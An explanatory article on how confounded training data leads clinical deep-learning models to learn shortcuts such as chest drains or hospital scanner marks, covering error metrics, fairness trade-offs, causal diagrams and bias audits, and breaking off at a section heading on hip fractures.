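# Bias from confounded training data in clinical deep learning, and the design of bias audits for medical AI

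## How clinical prediction models are trained and how their errors are counted

A clinical prediction model estimates, from a patient's images or records, the probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. Many newer models are deep neural networks, which learn their rules from the data of past patients. In those data, a disease can be correlated with the hospital, the scanner or the patient's social group without any of these being a sign of the disease. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder. A network that relies on a confounder can score well in testing and then fail at another hospital, or miss more disease in some groups of patients than in others. A bias audit is a planned search for such errors.

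Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One of the conditions it detected was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by passing a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall. The network had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance.) A radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not. Drains appeared in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. Cases that doctors had already treated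 thus raised the overall AUC a good deal, and the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on somebody spotting the condition.

Newer networks have the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared large networks pre-trained on medical images for reuse in many tasks. With a simple classifier fitted on top, most did well on small pneumothoraces when the image showed a chest tube, but none did better than random guessing when it didn't.

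### Training data and test data

A deep network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input can be an X-ray, represented as a grid of brightness values, or a hospital record, represented as a list of laboratory results, diagnosis codes and dates. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1 for each disease. To set the weights, developers need data from past patients labelled as having or not having the disease. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) reports that software labelled the X-rays in the pneumothorax case by extracting keywords from radiologists' reports.

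The training program takes a small batch of examples, compares each output with its label and computes a penalty called the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The program uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. It makes those changes, moves to the next batch, and repeats this over many passes through the data. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, so if chest drains and collapsed lungs occur together often enough, detecting the drain lowers it too.

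Because a network with millions of weights can come close to memorising its examples, developers hold some patients back for testing. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, followed an ordinary routine with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They used 80% for training and 20% for testing, started from a standard image network pre-trained on everyday photographs, adjusted only its last layers, and stopped when ten further passes brought no real improvement. (A careful split goes by patient and not by image. The collection in the pneumothorax case has between three and four images per person, and the same ribcage on both sides of the split makes the test too easy.)

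A random split reveals memorising but not reliance on quirks of the source, because both parts come from the same scanners, wards and treatment habits. Sourget and colleagues also trained and tested the network on images with a rectangle over the lungs blanked out. Across the five conditions they studied, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for the same condition. Some chest conditions leave traces outside the lungs, so part of the network's performance may be legitimate, though this is harder to argue for pneumonia.

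Text can also contain quirks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the images removed. Without ever processing an X-ray, the model beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with on the held-out test questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording and structure of the questions contained enough clues to the answers, and were the same in the training and test sets.

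Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as its training data, while external validation uses patients from sites that supplied none of that data. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a chest X-ray model with an AUC of 0.87 on images from the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.74 on images from another institution. A drop like that can signal a problem but doesn't identify the cause, since patients, machines and labelling methods all change at once. A model can also do well on external data while relying on a shortcut, if the shortcut is present at the new site too. The same paper found that a pneumothorax classifier did better on patients with chest drains in both of the collections it tested, and hospitals everywhere treat the condition with drains.

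### Counting errors

A model's output is a number, and a doctor has to decide something. The operating threshold is the score above which the model flags a patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real example: ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. With the threshold at a risk of 10%, the results form a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix:

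| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 434 of 894, or 49%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the underdiagnosis rate. Specificity is the share of healthy patients (here, women with a benign tumour) whom the model does not flag, 296 of 460, or 64%. The remaining 36% is the false positive rate.

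All of these measures group patients by their true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the model runs. A doctor looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which here is 414 of 578, or 72%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease, here 296 of 316, or 94%.

The choice of threshold is a medical judgement. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer that correctly gets one, and clinicians from different countries suggested values from 5% to 40%. Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. *Tumor apparent diffusion coefficient combined with the lipid-to-creatine ratio* reports that, for a model that tells two kinds of brain tumour apart in 83 patients, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.70 lowered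 sensitivity from 95% to 74% and increased specificity from 80% to 91%.

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, without using a threshold. There are 434 × 460, or 199,640, ways to pair a woman who had cancer with one who did not, and ADNEX's AUC of 0.91 means that the woman with cancer had the higher score in about 91% of those pairs. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

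Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease. AUC doesn't measure this, because a model can rank patients very well and still underestimate nearly all their risks. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as its 894 predicted risks add up to roughly 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer.

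Predictive values have a further peculiarity, which is that they depend on who walks through the door. Suppose ADNEX kept its sensitivity and specificity exactly while doctors used it on populations in which cancer is rarer. For every 10,000 women the counts would be:

| Prevalence | Flagged, with cancer | Flagged, without cancer | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (as in the study) | 4,631 | 1,834 | 72% |
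| 10% | 954 | 3,209 | 23% |
| 1% | 95 | 3,530 | 2.6% |

The model is the same in every row. As cancer becomes rarer, there are fewer true alarms and more false ones, because more of the women are healthy. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably shift as well, because a clinic that sees fewer cancers tends to see earlier ones. Even if they stayed the same, a family doctor could not use a hospital's figure.

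### What "bias" means

For an audit, bias is systematic error that differs between groups of patients or between settings. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. They trained a network to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, on images from two scanners of the same make and model. They arranged the data so that disease status correlated with the scanner. The network did well on test images with the same correlation and steadily worse as they weakened or reversed it. It also tended to classify images from one scanner as diseased and images from the other as healthy, so its sensitivity and specificity depended on the scanner. A network trained without the correlation did not have this difference between scanners.

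Random error, by contrast, shrinks as the number of patients grows. If a model has a true sensitivity of 95% in every group and is tested on 20 diseased patients from one group, it will miss three or more of them about one time in thirteen by chance, giving a measured sensitivity of 85% or less. With 2,000 diseased patients, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, but the gap between Bender and colleagues' two scanners would remain.

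Statisticians also call an estimator "biased" when its average over many repeated samples differs from the true value. An estimate of a model's performance can be unbiased in this sense even when the model is biased in the other. For example, a team that tests a model on randomly chosen patients from one hospital gets an essentially unbiased estimate of its sensitivity at that hospital, even if the model misses twice as many cancers in women as in men.

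### Fairness measures, and why they collide

Researchers mostly use three criteria to compare a model's errors across groups. Equal sensitivity means that diseased patients are equally likely to be flagged in every group. Equal false positive rate means that healthy patients are equally likely to be flagged in every group. Calibration within groups means that a given predicted risk corresponds to the same observed frequency of disease in each group. For a yes-or-no flag, this means equal predictive values.

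All three sound like things one would want at once. When prevalence differs between groups, a model that makes any errors generally cannot deliver them together. Take two groups of 100 patients, with 50 diseased in group A and 20 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B, error rates as in A | Group B, predictive value as in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 | 4 |
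| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% |

When the error rates are equal, a flagged patient has an 80% chance of disease in group A but only a 50% chance in group B. To make a flag equally reliable in both groups, the model has to flag far fewer of group B's healthy patients. Keeping the error rates equal would leave 16 false positives in group B, so a predictive value of 80% would require 64 true positives, but the group has only 20 diseased patients.

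The general rule follows from the definitions. With p for prevalence and PPV for positive predictive value,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits this identity to a 2017 paper by Chouldechova. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but differ in p, their false positive rates must differ, unless PPV is 100%, in which case both rates are zero.

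Part of this conflict can be avoided if the model outputs a risk as well as a flag. In group A, 40 of the 50 flagged patients and 10 of the 50 unflagged patients are diseased, so the correct risks are 80% and 20%. In group B, with the same error rates, they are 50% and 6%. A model that outputs these risks is calibrated in both groups, and any threshold between 20% and 50% reproduces the same flags, with equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) builds on this separation of score and decision. However, a flag still corresponds to a different risk in each group, and diseased patients' average score is 68% in group A but 41% in group B. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves that calibrated scores cannot avoid this sort of mismatch unless the predictions are perfect. Prevalence fixes the ratio between healthy patients' average score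 and diseased patients' average shortfall from 100%, so groups with different prevalence cannot match on both.

The two-risk example is also unusually convenient. In the worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the group with the higher prevalence has the higher false positive rate and the lower underdiagnosis rate at every threshold the two groups share. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 makes the false positive rates equal, at about 27%, but two patients with the same predicted risk can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

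Which measure to relax depends on how the model is used. The same book suggests equal underdiagnosis rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician compares with a single threshold. A well-calibrated model with one threshold will usually have unequal false positive rates when the disease is more common in one group than in another, so unequal rates do not by themselves show that a model relies on a confounder.

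## What confounding is, and how it makes predictions biased

Unequal error rates can come from a difference in prevalence alone, so an auditor who suspects a confounder also needs an explanation of how the data arose. Statisticians draw this explanation as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a test for drawing an arrow: A causes B if forcing A to take a different value would change how likely B is, with everything else held fixed. One of their examples is sunlight, which raises vitamin D levels and also damages skin cells:

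vitamin D ← sunlight → skin-cell damage

People with a lot of vitamin D tend to have more damaged skin, so one predicts the other. But vitamin D pills would not damage anybody's skin, and among people with equal exposure to the sun the association disappears. Sunlight is the confounder. For a model that detects pneumonia on X-rays, the equivalent diagram is

scanner marks on the image ← hospital → pneumonia → shadows in the lungs

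"Scanner marks" here means anything in the image that depends on the machine or on the habits of its operators. The arrow from hospital to pneumonia is shorthand for differences in the patients each hospital treats, since few patients catch pneumonia there. A hospital with a large emergency department, for example, draws sicker people. Two variables joined by a chain of arrows are correlated, whichever way the arrows point, unless two arrowheads meet at a variable between them. The marks therefore correlate with pneumonia, and a network can lower its loss by detecting them. Leaving out an arrow also assumes that there is no direct effect, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in the preprint of the same article.

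### Four things that resemble confounding

A **mediator** lies on the causal path between two variables. Sunlight causes skin cancer by damaging cells, so cell damage is a mediator. Researchers who compared only people with equal cell damage would wrongly conclude that sunlight is harmless, because the comparison removes the effect they are studying. The chest drains in the pneumothorax case are also mediators, since they lie on the path from the collapsed lung to the X-ray. No common cause of the collapsed lung and the X-ray is involved, so confounders are only one source of shortcuts.

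**Selection bias** arises when two variables both affect who gets into the data. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have a broken rib and 1,000 have pneumonia, and that the two conditions are independent, so 100 people have both. The hospital X-rays everyone with either condition and one in ten of the rest. Among the X-rayed patients, 10% of those with a broken rib have pneumonia, compared with 53% of those without one. A network trained on these images would learn that a broken rib is evidence against pneumonia, although the two are unrelated in the town. Statisticians call a common effect like "got an X-ray" a collider, because two arrowheads meet there in a causal diagram. Unlike holding a confounder fixed, which removes a false association, holding a collider fixed creates one, and a dataset of only X-rayed patients holds this collider fixed.

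Selection can distort data in simpler ways. Castro and colleagues mention that dermatologists biopsy only skin lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions doesn't resemble skin lesions in general. Developers also select when they balance a training set so that half the patients are diseased.

**Under-representation** can bias predictions without any false association, because a model learns a disease badly in a group that supplies few examples. *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with chest X-ray data in which 56.7% of patients are White and fewer than 11% are Asian. The shortage matters most when the disease looks different in the smaller group. *CIPHER* also gives the example of a collapsed lung, which looks different in a small chest than in a large one. Adding images from the under-represented group will help, but adding images from the same confounded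 source will not remove confounding, because each new batch contains the same association.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between two datasets, whereas confounding can exist within one. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model trained on scans of mostly younger men from a powerful MRI machine, then used in a clinic with a weaker machine and older men. Both the images and the patients have shifted. If the two kinds of scan are combined in one dataset, image quality correlates with age and age with cancer, so a network may learn that a blurry scan means a higher risk. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) illustrate how confounding and shift combine to cause harm when a confounder links the disease to another visible trait in the training data and the correlation reverses in the test data.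 Without a shift, a model that relies on the confounder still scores well.

### Two hospitals, worked through

Let hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 X-rays. Pneumonia prevalence is 30% at A and 2% at B.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 9,800 |

A model that detects only which hospital an image came from would output a risk of 30% for every patient at A and 2% for every patient at B. Its AUC is calculated by pairing each of the 3,200 patients with pneumonia with each of the 16,800 without, which makes 53.76 million pairs. In 29.4 million of them (3,000 × 9,800), the ill patient was at A and the healthy one at B, so the model ranks them correctly. It ranks 1.4 million pairs (200 × 7,000) in the wrong order. The other 22.96 million are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (29.4 + 11.48) / 53.76, or 0.76.

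Every patient within a hospital gets the same score, so the AUC at each hospital is 0.5. The model is still perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, because its scores match the actual pneumonia rates of 30% at A and 2% at B. A developer who looked only at the pooled AUC and a calibration plot would think the model performs reasonably well, even though it cannot tell which patients within a hospital have pneumonia.

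The same patients can be divided into two social groups of 10,000 each. Hospital A treats 80% of group X and 20% of group Y. Within each hospital, prevalence is the same in both groups. The model flags every patient at hospital A.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia, at A (flagged) | 2,400 | 600 |
| With pneumonia, at B (missed) | 40 | 160 |
| Without pneumonia, at A (flagged) | 5,600 | 1,400 |
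| Without pneumonia, at B (not flagged) | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| Sensitivity | 2,400 / 2,440 = 98% | 600 / 760 = 79% |
| False positive rate | 5,600 / 7,560 = 74% | 1,400 / 9,240 = 15% |

The underdiagnosis rate is 1.6% in group X and 21% in group Y, about thirteen times as high, although group membership is not among the model's inputs. The images reveal a patient's group only indirectly, through the hospital. Guessing X for patients at A and Y for patients at B would be right 80% of the time. Developers could not remove that clue without removing the hospital signal, which is the only signal this model uses. Comparing positive predictive values would miss the gap, because they are 30% in both groups. The gap vanishes if an auditor compares the groups within each hospital, because the model flags everyone at A and no one at B. The gap therefore comes from where people go for care, but it is still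 harmful, since 160 people in group Y go home with untreated pneumonia.

Real models fall between this one and an ideal one. Suppose a network also detects real signs in the lungs, well enough for an AUC of 0.80 within each hospital, and combines them optimally with the hospital's identity. If the scores for the lung signs are normally distributed, its pooled AUC is about 0.89. The extra 0.09 doesn't help a doctor at either hospital decide which of two patients is ill.

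### Whether prediction needs a causal story

A prediction model's inputs don't have to cause the outcome. Vitamin D levels can help predict who has skin damage whether or not vitamin D causes it, and knowing a patient's hospital does help predict pneumonia.

That is correct only when and where whatever produces the association is in place. Vitamin D stops being a guide to skin damage once half the population takes pills. In the two-hospital example, the AUC of the hospital-only model falls from 0.76 to 0.5 if A and B come to have the same prevalence. If B takes over the emergency service, so that the two prevalences swap, the AUC falls to 0.24, which is worse than chance. A third hospital with the same scanner as A would get an alarm for every patient. We should therefore ask whether an association is stable. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*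 (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) defines stability for prediction models to mean that, given the predictors, the probability of the outcome is the same in every population, though how common the predictors are may vary. The review gives the example of a watermark that one hospital prints on its heart traces, which fails this condition at the first hospital without the watermark. *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts as associations that are easy to represent but unstable.

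A causal diagram helps to predict which associations will hold in a new population. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) compares two single predictors of Alzheimer's disease. The gene variant APOE ε4 is a cause of the disease. If 30% of carriers have Alzheimer's in one country, about 30% should have it in a country with fewer carriers, provided the gene acts in the same way there. A high level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spine is an effect of the disease. Suppose (the figures are illustrative) that 80% of people with Alzheimer's have high tau and 10% of people without it do. In a memory clinic where half the patients have the disease, a person with high tau has an 89% chance of having it. In a population with a prevalence of 10%, the chance is 47%. Because predictive values depend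 on prevalence, a model trained in the clinic would greatly overestimate risk in the second population.

Models should not be limited to the causes of an outcome. Almost everything a radiologist looks for on an X-ray is an effect of disease, so a causes-only rule would exclude nearly all of it. Piccininni and colleagues simulated 100,000 datasets and found that models using only the direct causes of an outcome were worse calibrated, on average, than models that also used its effects and the other causes of those effects. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, by Nastl and Hardt, compared models on 16 real prediction tasks in health, employment, education and other fields. Models with all available features predicted better in new settings than models restricted to causal ones. Those tasks use tables of facts about people, in which no single unreliable feature dominates,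 so the result is weak evidence about a network that can identify a scanner. It is still evidence against discarding predictors only because they are not causes. The tau test remains useful in the second population after a correction for lower prevalence, because the effect of the disease on tau is stable. A scanner mark has no such stable relationship to disease, so the same correction would not make it reliable.

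Ploddi and colleagues note that the causal methods all assume researchers already know which predictors are stable. This is a practical weakness because a diagram can be wrong if the person who drew it had incomplete or mistaken knowledge.

### Castro, Walker and Glocker: which way the arrow points

Castro and colleagues first ask whether the label in an imaging dataset caused the image or the image caused the label. To find out, they imagine editing the image. If this could change the label, the image causes the label, and predicting the label is a *causal* task. Examples are a radiologist's outline of a tumour and a dermatologist's rating of a mole as "suspicious". Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a laboratory result from its biopsy, because the disease caused the mole's appearance. Predicting that result is an *anticausal* task, because it runs from effect to cause.

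Labels from radiology reports are harder to place. A report describes the image, but its writer may also have had blood results, which no amount of editing would alter. (The case matters because so many public X-ray collections take their labels from reports.)

The causal direction of a task determines which kinds of shift can occur between two sites. Population and annotation shift affect causal tasks, prevalence and manifestation shift affect anticausal tasks, and acquisition shift can affect either. The repairs in the table come from Castro and colleagues, and the checks follow from the definitions.

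| Shift | What differs between sites | How to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients' anatomy, through age, sex, diet or genes | Compare patient characteristics | Often none, if the training patients cover the whole range |
| Annotation | The label that the same image would get | Have both sites label the same images | Relabel under one policy |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Compare shares of confirmed cases | Reweight, using the new prevalence |
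| Manifestation | How the disease changes the body | Compare confirmed cases side by side | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | How the machine turns a body into an image | Scan the same patients on both machines | Align and standardise the images |

Adjusting a model's predictions for prevalence is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a model that relies on real lung signs was trained at hospital A, where the odds of pneumonia are 30 to 70. At hospital B the odds are 2 to 98, which is 21 times lower. A predicted risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, therefore becomes odds of 4 to 21 at B, a risk of 16%. This adjustment works only if pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals.

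One kind of shift can also make another harder to correct. A common treatment for acquisition shift is to transform the images, or the network's internal representation of them, until the two sites look alike. Castro and colleagues warn that this may fail or do harm when prevalence also differs. In the example, if 30% of A's images show pneumonia and 2% of B's do, making the two sets look alike means making sick lungs look like healthy ones.

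### Jones and colleagues: prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year, turned the same tools on differences between groups of patients. They split an image into two parts: features that the disease causes, and features that reveal an attribute such as sex, race or hospital. A dataset is unbiased if, once the disease features are known, the attribute features add nothing:

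P(label | disease features, attribute features) = P(label | disease features)

The two-hospital data fail this test because the scanner marks change the probability of pneumonia even when the lungs look the same. Data can fail it in three basic ways, depending on where an arrow from the attribute points. If it points to the disease, the groups have different prevalence. If it points to the disease features, the same disease looks different in different groups. If it points to the label, annotators or doctors apply different criteria to different groups. For each case, Jones and colleagues give one example in which a model should use the attribute and one in which it should not.

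| Disparity | The model should use it | The model should not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common cancer looks in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later, at a more advanced stage |
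| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis from a scan | Labelling software makes more mistakes on reports in one language than in another |

No analysis of the data can distinguish the causal structures of the two examples in each row. An auditor can calculate that a disease is twice as prevalent in one group as in another, but has to learn from people who know the patients and the clinics whether the difference reflects biology or a shortage of clinics.

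The repairs differ a good deal. An unwanted prevalence disparity is the most tractable: developers can collect more data, resample the groups so that they have equal prevalence, or train the network to discard information about the attribute. For an unwanted presentation disparity, Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except better data. Nor is a gap in accuracy good evidence of bias here, since nothing guarantees that a disease is equally easy to detect in every group. An unwanted annotation disparity spoils the test labels along with the training labels, so measured performance is unreliable too, and somebody may have to relabel the data under one policy. (Biased labels have a section of their own below.)

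Whether a disparity in the data reaches the predictions also depends on whether the network can detect the attribute. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, show this by splitting the prediction by group:

P(disease | image) = sum over groups of P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

If the scanner marks identify the hospital, the last factor is 1 for one hospital and 0 for the other, and patients with uninformative lungs get a predicted risk of 30% or 2%, depending on their hospital. If the two hospitals' images are indistinguishable, such patients all get the average, 16%, and the confounder doesn't affect their predictions. How well networks can detect a confounder varies widely. In Jones and Glocker's measurements, networks could tell a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.64 from photographs of the retina and 0.99 from chest X-rays.

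In their primer, Jones and Glocker prove that when the test data have the same distribution as the training data, forcing a network to discard all information about an attribute harms its performance if an ordinary network would have used that information. In the two-hospital example, the network that combines lung signs with the hospital has a pooled AUC of 0.89, which falls to 0.80 if the network is forced to ignore the hospital. Anyone comparing the two versions on a random split of the pooled data would therefore pick the first, which is the worse model for every hospital other than A and B. A fair comparison needs test data without the unwanted association, so somebody must first decide which association is unwanted.

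### When a confounder is also a real risk factor

Age fits the definition of a confounder because older people have more heart and lung disease and their chests look different on an X-ray. It is the usual hard case because any doctor would also take it into account.

Suppose a shadow is ten times as common on the X-rays of patients with a disease as on those of patients without it, and 20% of 75-year-olds who come for an X-ray have the disease, compared with 2% of 30-year-olds. A patient with the shadow then has a 71% risk of disease at 75 and a 17% risk at 30. A model that estimates both risks correctly and uses a threshold of 50% flags only the older patient. Using age correctly therefore still leads to more underdiagnosis among the young, which is the usual result of applying one threshold to groups with different prevalence.

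Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, found this pattern in networks they trained on two public X-ray collections, to detect fluid around the lungs in one and an enlarged heart in the other. The networks had more difficulty with diseased patients the younger they were and with healthy patients the older they were. Kurian and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely too heavily on age, which is plausible, but some such pattern would appear even if the networks did not.

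To decide whether a model should use a variable, a developer should first ask what would happen to the outcome if the variable changed. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness* (2024) separates variables that directly cause the outcome from those that merely share a cause with it. If a clinic's patients grow older, more of them will have Alzheimer's disease, and the model's predictions should reflect that. Buying a new scanner doesn't change the patients' lungs, so it shouldn't change predictions about them. The next step is to check that the relation between age and disease holds at several hospitals, including the one that will use the model. Good calibration by age in the original data is not enough, since the hospital-only model was perfectly calibrated in its own data and still useless.

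If it is acceptable for the model to use age, it is better to supply it as an explicit input. Castro and colleagues suggest in their preprint that when the age mix varies between sites, a model should take age as an input alongside the image, which blocks the path from site through age to the image. Jones and colleagues make a similar suggestion for cases where a network cannot judge age accurately from the image. An explicit input also lets an auditor change the recorded age and see how the output changes, which is much harder when the network infers age from bones.

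Forcing a network to ignore age did not reliably reduce age bias in Kurian and colleagues' experiments. They mainly measured how much the true and false positive rates changed per decade of age. For the enlarged-heart task, the change was about 32% with ordinary training. Training the network to discard age reduced it to 22% when training and test patients had the same age mix, but it was 32% again when the two mixes differed most. Their own method, which penalises only the linear trend of error with age, gave 18% and 23% under the same two conditions and lowered the AUC by about 0.003 on average. That is a better result, although a real risk factor can also produce a steady rise with age, and AUC would not show whether the method had damaged calibration.

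An association is often partly real and partly due to confounding. If hospital A's patients are both older and sicker, some of the link between age and pneumonia in the pooled data comes from differences between hospitals. Comparing older and younger patients within each hospital separates the two parts, as long as the dataset records which hospital each image came from.

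## How neural networks learn shortcuts from confounded data

A confounder in the training data affects a model's predictions only if the network learns to rely on it. Ordinary training lowers the average loss and does not favor signs of disease over other predictive features. If a scanner mark lowers the loss faster than a lung shadow does, the network gives weight to the mark sooner.

### Why training adopts a confounder

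A toy model with two inputs can illustrate the process. One input is a faint disease sign, which is +0.1 in every ill patient and −0.1 in every healthy one. The other is a scanner mark, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of patients. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of disease, where a sum of zero means 50%. Both weights start at zero.

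How far the program moves a weight depends on how steeply the loss falls as that weight grows. For cross-entropy, one patient's contribution to the slope is the input multiplied by the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. The contribution is positive if the input points to the correct answer and negative if it points to the wrong one. At the start the error is 0.5 for everybody, so the average slopes are:

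scanner mark: 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.4

disease sign: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The scanner's weight grows eight times as fast, although the disease sign is never wrong. Before long the model gives a probability of 90% to the answer the mark indicates. The error is then 0.1 for nine patients in ten and 0.9 for the tenth, so the slope for the disease sign drops to (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 0.1, or 0.018. If the mark matched the label in 99% of patients, the slope would drop to 0.002, because a more reliable shortcut leaves less loss to drive learning of the disease.

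With unlimited training, this toy model would eventually switch to the disease sign, because the sign predicts the disease perfectly. Real disease signs are imperfect, and developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out patients stops improving. Those patients tend to come from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the scanner mark predicts disease in them too.

Changing the numbers shows what a confounder needs. It has to predict the label: if the mark matched the label in only half the patients, its slope would be zero. The network has to be able to read it from the input, since a mark that leaves no trace in the image also has a slope of zero. And it has to be easier to learn than the disease. If the disease sign were ±1, its slope would be 0.5 against the mark's 0.4, and the model would favour the disease from the first step. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025),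 in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, use the established term "simplicity bias" for networks' preference for easy features. (Auditors have scores for how well a confounder predicts the label and how readable it is, called utility and detectability, which come up later.)

The slopes are averages over patients, so ten times as many patients from the same hospitals would give the same slopes and leave the incentive to use the confounder unchanged. Extra data can help indirectly, by including enough diseased patients for the network to learn a faint sign it would otherwise miss.

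### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran the experiment that made the problem widely known. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept Indiana for external validation. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

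| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospital systems appeared to perform very well on the combined test set, but within each system it was no better than the network trained on that system alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the same combined set.

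Zech and colleagues then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, each half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with an overall prevalence of 5%, and varied only the split of cases between the two sites. With equal prevalence, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% prevalence at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The reverse imbalance gave 0.849 on the combined set and 0.683 in Indiana.

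Overfitting cannot explain this, because every score came from patients the networks had not trained on. A difference in equipment alone cannot explain it either, because all five training sets had that difference. The evidence of harm elsewhere is weaker than the evidence of inflated internal scores, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the natural data, the network trained on both systems had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana.

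A network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

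A single hospital's data can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

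### Hip fractures

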